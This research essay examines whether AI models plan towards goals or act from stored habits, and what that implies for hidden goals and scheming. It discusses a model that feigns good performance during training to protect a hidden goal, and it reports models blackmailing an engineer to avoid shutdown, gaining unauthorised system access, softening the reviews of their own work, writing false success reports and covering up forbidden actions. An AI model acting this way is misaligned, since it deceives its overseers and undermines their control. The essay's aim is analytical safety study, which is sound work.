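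New designs may weaken this reliance on text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can perform any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Developers gave up recurrence partly because it slows training on existing text, which a transformer can process all at once. Reinforcement learning already generates its text one token at a time, so recurrence slows it less.

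*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say GPT-6 Astra already does less of its reasoning in visible text. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes tracking how much serial computation a system can do outside readable text. Developers can calculate this maximum from the design before training, but they need tests like Greenblatt's to find out how much of it a trained model can use.

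### Problems without a stored answer

The best evidence that models do more than retrieve answers comes from problems that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules they have to discover by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

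The gap between these two scores shows that the software around a model can greatly affect its score. Even the lower score is far higher than stored solutions could achieve if the games were new to the model. But developers may have trained it on many similar games, so it could have learned reusable methods for exploring a game and testing guesses about its rules.

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of this uncertainty, because no training text contains the solution. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, needs exponential time. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input.

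A model can't retrieve an algorithm that nobody has written down, so these systems can't be working only from a table of complete answers, or only from closely similar solved problems in their training data. The lookup theory could still be true in a looser form, in which the model looks up methods instead of solutions.

A proof can be new even if every step is a standard technique. The heuristics hypothesis allows for this because it attributes generalisation to new combinations of learned pieces. Written reasoning gives a model room to combine thousands of these pieces and to try another combination when one fails. A system that generates many candidate proofs and keeps the one that passes a checker is searching even by Vendrov's narrow definition, although each candidate may come from learned responses and the comparison may happen outside the network.

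## What happens to goal-directed computation

A system that searches for a proof aims only to produce a valid one. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues worried about a model that selects actions for their effects on the world, guided by goals its developers didn't choose. Whether training produces such a model depends partly on what happens to planning that has proved useful. Training could replace the planning with stored responses, which are no longer directed at a goal, or it could keep the planning and simplify the goals.

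### Telling a goal from a habit

Psychologists have a test for this in animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it expects food and wants it, or because past rewards have left it with a habit. The two look identical until the experimenters change the value of the outcome:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unpleasant, for instance by giving the rat a drug that causes nausea after it eats them.
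3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

Once the pellets have been made unpleasant, a rat that presses to get them should press less from the start of the test, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on. The test has to leave out the pellets, because a bad result after each press would gradually weaken a habit too. In classic experiments, rats with moderate practice pressed less, but heavily practised rats often didn't. Later studies, especially of people, have not always found that extra practice has this effect.

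A planner scores an action *a* by adding up its possible outcomes *o*:

score(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *V*(*o*)

where *P* is the chance of each outcome and *V* is its current value. Suppose pressing the lever brings a pellet worth 10 on 90% of attempts, and pulling a chain brings sugar water worth 6 equally often. Pressing scores 9 and pulling scores 5.4. If nausea lowers the value of a pellet to −2, pressing falls to −1.8 and the planner pulls the chain. A habit stores only the totals, 9 and 5.4, so it still favours the lever.

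Closing a bridge changes *P*, because the usual turns no longer lead to the hospital. The outcome-change test changes *V* and leaves the routes alone. Suppose a model that directs ambulances is told in its prompt that the hospital's emergency department has moved to a clinic across town. If the model has learned to respond to "emergency" with the usual list of turns, it will keep sending ambulances to the hospital. It achieved the old goal while nothing changed, but it wasn't pursuing that goal in the sense that matters here.

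Hubinger and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from its actions, from any objective the system uses to choose those actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. A compiled habit has one too, but that objective is a poor guide to behaviour after the outcome changes.

A system that plans can still fail the test. The Sokoban network plans routes to its targets, but it has no input that could indicate that the targets had become worthless. Habits can also serve a goal, as when a driver plans where to go and changes gear without thinking.

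A model might also pass the test without planning. Language models have read many instructions to go to one place instead of another, so a simple heuristic could handle the notice about the clinic. A stricter test would convey the change indirectly, perhaps through a staff email that mentions the last surgeon has left. It would also check whether everything that served the old outcome changes together, including the route, the phone call ahead and the bed reservation. These should change together in a planner because they all depend on the same value, while a model with separate habits would need to correct each one separately.

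### Sub-goals as pre-computation

Training can also save computation without removing the planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could build sub-goals that usually serve the training objective into the model as goals in their own right, which they call proxies. The model would then not have to work out those sub-goals each time it runs.

Evolution, for example, selects for genes that spread, but it produced people who care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out why each of these matters to that goal. Such a child would have no reason to avoid stubbing a toe until they realised that the injury might slightly lower their chances of reproducing twenty years later.

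Suppose a model can take 50 sequential steps before each decision (the figures here are invented). If it needs 20 to work out how food affects reproduction, it has 30 left for planning and scores 8. If it simply values food, it can use all 50 for planning and scores 9, even though food is an imperfect guide to reproduction. Training then favours the model that values food. In a new environment where extra food brings disease, that model may score 3 while the other still scores 8.

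Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword". It discourages search, but if a model searches anyway, the penalty favours goals that are quick to evaluate over goals that match the training objective. A penalty on description length doesn't solve the problem. Many more wrong goals than right ones fit the training data, so some of the wrong ones are probably simpler.

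Complicated environments add to the pressure towards proxy goals, because they offer more possible proxies and using them saves the model more computation. The varied training that favours a general planner may therefore give it goals that match the training objective less closely. Gradient descent may also find proxy goals first, because a circuit that predicts which actions bring food is useful by itself, while a circuit that connects food to reproduction helps only once the first one exists.

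Hubinger and colleagues support this argument with reasoning, not experiments. The argument also has a limit, because a proxy is worth storing only if its connection to the training objective is fairly stable. If food were harmful in a third of the training environments, a model that always sought food would do badly in those environments, and training would correct it.

Proxies also make the outcome-change test harder to read. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. A model that seeks button presses and one that seeks light behave identically there, and so would one with a habit of reaching for the button. Two changes tell all three apart, provided the model can observe them:

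| Model | The lamp is unplugged | The button is moved |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of reaching for the button | Keeps reaching | Reaches for the old place |
| Planner that seeks button presses | Keeps pressing | Finds the button and presses it |
| Planner that seeks light | Stops pressing | Finds the button and presses it |

If the only test were to unplug the lamp, a planner with a proxy goal would seem to be acting from habit. Mistaking it for a habitual system would be a serious error, because the planner could go to great lengths to reach a button.

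### The speed argument against hidden goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the possibility that a planner with the wrong goal might still behave perfectly in training. Suppose a model has a long-term goal that its developers would not want. It could reason that training might change this goal, that good performance would prevent the change, and that it should therefore do what training rewards until it has more power. A model that simply aims to do the task well behaves the same way without this reasoning, so if training removes unnecessary steps, it should remove the reasoning too.

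Besides the extra work of deciding to perform well, the model has to keep checking whether it could now act on its hidden goal undetected, while its developers may be setting traps. If it sabotages some of its work in the meantime, it has to conceal that too. Carlsmith expects the initial decision to be fairly easy for a capable model, the checking to be harder and the sabotage harder still.

On the other side is a possible saving in complexity. Almost any long-term goal would give a model the same reason to perform well, so training could settle on a very simple one, whereas a model without a hidden agenda has to represent the particular thing its developers want. Carlsmith compares the two costs roughly:

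- **Time.** A network with 1,000 layers might perform just under 10,000 steps in sequence. If the reasoning from the hidden goal takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation.
- **Space.** Representing a concept such as honesty might take at most a million of a trillion parameters, or 0.0001%.

As a percentage, the extra time is a thousand times larger than the space saved, and Carlsmith's best guess is that it outweighs that saving. But he adds that both could easily be "in the noise" compared with factors such as when developers stop training. The two percentages also measure different resources, and nobody knows how gradient descent trades one off against the other.

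Scheming may take no extra time, because a forward pass has a fixed length and a network can run other calculations in parallel. Ten steps of scheming would hurt performance only if they delayed or displaced something useful. The argument that training disfavours scheming because it requires extra reasoning is stronger when a model writes out its reasoning under a length penalty. Carlsmith mentions time pressure, limited computation and readable written plans as ways to put scheming at a greater disadvantage, though they could also make a model less capable.

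Carlsmith also considers whether a hidden goal would make a model worse at its task. In one thought experiment, two people stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it to be paid at the end and spend the money on a passion for paperclips. The first might develop better habits and a finer sense of what makes a good stack. Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument because people often work very well for purely practical reasons. The argument still fits the general case for shortcuts, because a model that uses its capacity for rules about the task itself has less need for a distant goal.

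### What next-token prediction rewards

A more basic objection to hidden goals applies in pretraining, where reasoning about future power doesn't help a network predict that the next word is "purple". Training directly strengthens arithmetic, grammar and factual knowledge because they do help predict text. Sceptics point out that language models still struggled for years to multiply long numbers in one pass. Since training rewards correct multiplication whenever it appears, it would be odd if it built a scheming circuit sooner.

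Sceptics also warn that even if a model can write out a scheme over hundreds of tokens, as a human character might, it may not be able to scheme within a single forward pass.

The comparison with multiplication is weaker than it looks. Multiplying long numbers takes many dependent steps, while the argument for behaving well in training may take about six. Training in stages also taught GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers without written working, so the earlier failures didn't show a fixed limit. Human text also contains plenty of deception, and a model that predicts the words of a character lying to a friend already has to represent what the character wants and what the friend believes.

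If a model plans when it does ordinary tasks, training keeps strengthening its planning circuits, and the model could use those same circuits to pursue a hidden goal. Only the goal would need to be different, and it may take up very little of the network.

These replies show that a hidden goal is possible, but not why training would produce one. The sceptics' point is strongest for plain prediction, where a model's future influence doesn't affect the loss. It is weaker for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where working towards distant outcomes earns reward.

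### Stored conclusions and idle circuits

A model might use amortised optimisation here too, storing the conclusion of its reasoning instead of repeating the reasoning each time. It could work out once that performing well serves its goal, and afterwards just perform well.

However, a language model can't remember from one training example to the next its conclusion that it should perform well, because only changes to its weights carry over. Gradient descent would have to strengthen "perform well" as a stored response. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that training might then keep this response and discard the goal that first led to it. The model would perform well out of habit, or because it now values good performance.

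The outcome-change test can in principle show whether a model's hidden goal or a stored response controls its behaviour. When the model learns that good performance no longer protects the goal, its behaviour should change if the goal is still in control and otherwise stay the same. Checking for a chance to act on the goal is harder to replace with a stored response, because the answer depends on the situation. A model that still intends to act on its goal therefore can't avoid all of this computation.

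A goal could also survive because training does little to remove it. A circuit that has no effect on the output receives no gradient, so only weight decay acts on it. Suppose each training step shrinks an idle weight by 0.003%. After 1,000 steps, about 97% of the weight is left, and after 100,000 steps, about 5% is left. Pretraining is long enough to remove some idle circuits, but a short round of later training would barely shrink them. A goal that shares its weights with useful circuits could last much longer than this suggests.

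The speed argument therefore gives a modest reason to expect fewer hidden goals, mainly because of the repeated checking. It gives little reason to expect that training would remove a hidden goal that had already formed.

### Whether open-ended work needs planning

Even if training turns most short tasks into habits, longer tasks might still require planning. Steven Byrnes makes a strong version of this argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He begins by arguing that random actions would almost never lead to achievements such as founding a company and running it for years, or inventing a new scientific paradigm, so something must explain how an AI finds actions that do.

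Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice for how an AI system gets its abilities. One is imitation, where a model predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. The other is what he calls consequentialism, where a system searches for actions that fulfil its desires about the future. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. On his account, AI reaches superintelligence only if developers change language models to rely on consequentialism or replace them with something that does.

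Byrnes defends the claim about imitation with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are left in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a comparable position invented language, science and industry without any outside training data. To do the same, the models would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects errors to build up until the process failed. He argues that only a test of what works could prevent this, and that as the models kept learning from such a test, the influence of the original human text would fade.

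Byrnes also claims that consequentialism makes AI ruthless by default, because a search for whatever maximises an objective finds ways around the intention behind it. For example, such an AI would treat a rule against lying as a rule against being caught lying. This claim needs more support than the first, because a system can plan towards an outcome and still give weight to honesty, as people do. Byrnes agrees that human social instincts have this effect, but thinks nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent into a powerful planner.

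Byrnes's critics reply that a good enough imitation of human inventors would include their habits of learning and their scruples. One suggestion is to keep training a model's character while it learns, but Byrnes doubts that the effect would last. He argues that character training works because a promise to be honest usually comes before honest words in human text, and that this connection would weaken as the weights moved away from what the model had learned from people. A separate fixed judge could grade the model instead, but a strong optimiser might learn to fool the judge.

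AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis went beyond copying known results, which casts doubt on whether imitation and consequentialism are the only options. Byrnes could answer that reinforcement learning had already added some consequentialism, or that one discovery is still far from centuries of cumulative progress. But a proof checker provides the kind of test he says open-ended learning needs, and it tests whether a proof is correct. A system could search very hard for proofs without having any preference about the wider world. Running a company has no such checker, so it is a better test of his argument.

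### Shaped cognition

The contrary view is that language models run on "shaped cognition". A consequentialist programming agent would search for the actions most likely to get the software written, and would find that seizing control of more computers is one of them. A shaped agent would have learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It may fully understand the argument for seizing computers, but the argument would not affect its actions because training never connected them.

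This view resembles the lookup-table model of shallow circuits, except that it concerns motives instead of mechanisms. It also fits much human skill. Experts often see the right move at once, while beginners who reason everything out from first principles make more mistakes. But reaching the Moon took an enormous amount of explicit planning towards an outcome.

Defenders of consequentialism accept that some models may work this way but doubt that it matters much. They argue that planning towards outcomes is so effective in competitive settings that a developer who restricts it will lose to one who doesn't. This argument is about which systems people will build, and it doesn't show that training for useful work turns shaped cognition into general planning without anyone intending it.

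### Goals that depend on the context

The dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* explores a position in between. One participant distinguishes systems that work towards a single fixed goal in every situation from systems that can work towards goals but pursue different ones, or none, depending on the situation. The participant thinks high capability requires the second kind of goal-directedness but not the first, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous.

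One example is an AI that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning. It has to set objectives, break them down, test ideas and revise its plans. It might also know how to break into a server to get more graphics processors, the chips that run its experiments. A defender of context-dependent goals would say it might never consider doing so, because it has learned to combine the tactics of human researchers, and breaking into servers isn't one of them. A system can look ahead when it plays chess but repeat old jokes without thinking about their effect, so this AI might plan its experiments without applying the same planning to servers.

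The other participant replies that research depends on a general pattern of noticing what is missing, finding a source and obtaining it. An AI that could do original research would have practised this pattern in thousands of forms. This participant claims that any truly new project would have more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the search for processors does, and that it would be strange if the pattern worked for all of those parts but failed for finding processors.

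The defender cannot refute this, but argues that as a model improves, it relies more on stored evaluations and habits, which combine more effectively into purposeful behaviour. For example, a chess program with excellent stored evaluations acts more purposefully than one with crude evaluations, even if both use the same search. The critic answers that once many small habits add up to planning that copes with unexpected obstacles, the whole system will generalise like a planner, whatever its parts are.

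This last point seems right and agrees with what the heuristics hypothesis implies about general reasoning, but it leaves open which actions the planner considers. There is also no agreed way to measure difference from the training data, as both participants recognise, so experience with real models is a better guide than intuition.

### How current models misbehave

Cases much like the server one have now occurred. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A setup mistake had given them internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness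 to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

These incidents are evidence against the reassuring version of context-dependent goals, in which a model never thinks of forbidden means. They are weaker evidence for a fixed goal that operates in every context, because Anthropic says the models were pursuing the task they had been given. The tests were also about hacking, and Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, so breaking into a system was much closer to the assigned work than it would be for an AI running a machine-learning experiment.

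Other misbehaviour looks more like habit. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that start other AIs to review their work and sometimes give those reviewers instructions that lead to softer reviews. It tentatively suggests that the models have learned a general tendency to play down problems. Some also write reports that convince reviewers they achieved things they did not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

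A model might write a convincing false report because it plans to deceive the reviewer, or because that style of writing earned reward in training. The outcome-change test would be a practical way to distinguish the two. Researchers could tell the model that the reviewer's verdict has no consequences, or that an honest account of failure will score higher. The false reports should then stop if the model was planning to deceive, but continue if it was overstating out of habit.

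Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A cover-up suggests planning more strongly than a rosy summary does, because it usually has to fit the particular evidence. But Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a short plan might never appear in the text.

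This evidence does not settle how dangerous current models are. In November 2025, before these incidents, Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but he was very concerned about future ones. Opportunistic misbehaviour is better explained by goals that vary with the task than by a single hidden goal, which should push behaviour in the same direction across many tasks. But a carefully hidden goal would leave less evidence, so the lack of a consistent direction is only mildly reassuring.

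### How far trained values carry over

Training a model on one kind of situation should improve its behaviour little in others if it learned good behaviour as a set of shortcuts, and more widely if it learned something general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on fictional dilemmas in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one dilemma, the model is about to be shut down and has discovered that the engineer responsible is having an affair.

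They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often it misbehaved:

| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and better ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same approach with more data | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
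| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, but the improvement was small. The advice conversations looked much less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Training on them matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader set of alignment tests.

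This fits the view that training on varied situations favours general-purpose reasoning. A reason such as "people should be able to overrule me" applies to far more cases than an example of declining to blackmail an engineer. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

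However, the quality of the data mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each response in the advice conversations to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in many ways, so the experiment can't show that the reasons alone made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain the mechanism.

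In their sample transcripts from before the training, the model reasons that a shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal, and concludes that it should use the affair as leverage. Afterwards, it lists five options, including blackmail, which it rejects as unethical. It compares options more than it did before. If these samples are typical, training seems to have left the planning in place and changed how the model judged the plans. But the transcripts may not reflect the computation that produced the answers.

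Some of what the model learned still depended on context. Before the additional training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answers somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. These values seem to belong partly to a character that a prompt can make more or less active.

Training on documents has given mixed results. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Researchers at Anthropic also found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

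But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the opposite. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse on tests closely related to their subject, but the effect tended to disappear after the model trained on reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed AIs behaving well or badly. The companies used different documents, models and later training. One possible explanation is that the effects of such documents last when later training builds on them and fade when it focuses on something else. OLMo3 checkpoints also differ in how well they resist harmful requests, which suggests that a model's state before fine-tuning affects the results.

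In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* similarly found that the obvious method worked narrowly. Together they suggest that training can produce broadly applicable values but often produces ones that apply only in particular contexts. This is some evidence against the view that a single goal, good or bad, governs all of a model's behaviour.

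### Good behaviour as a shortcut

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original blackmail problem mainly to gaps in safety training. Anthropic trained Claude 4 against harmful behaviour almost entirely on ordinary chats without software tools. They think that in a story where the model could send emails and act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

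To test the effect of variety, researchers added tool descriptions to the chats and varied the background instructions more. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. Misbehaviour on the agent tests still fell faster during training. We would expect this if the model had partly learned to behave well in response to the look of a chat. In that case, its good conduct was a shortcut that failed when the surroundings changed, like the stored route over the closed bridge.

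A model can therefore do harm without a hidden goal or any planning. If it habitually reports success, it may do so both in a casual summary, where little depends on it, and in a safety test of a bridge, regardless of what happens to the people who cross.
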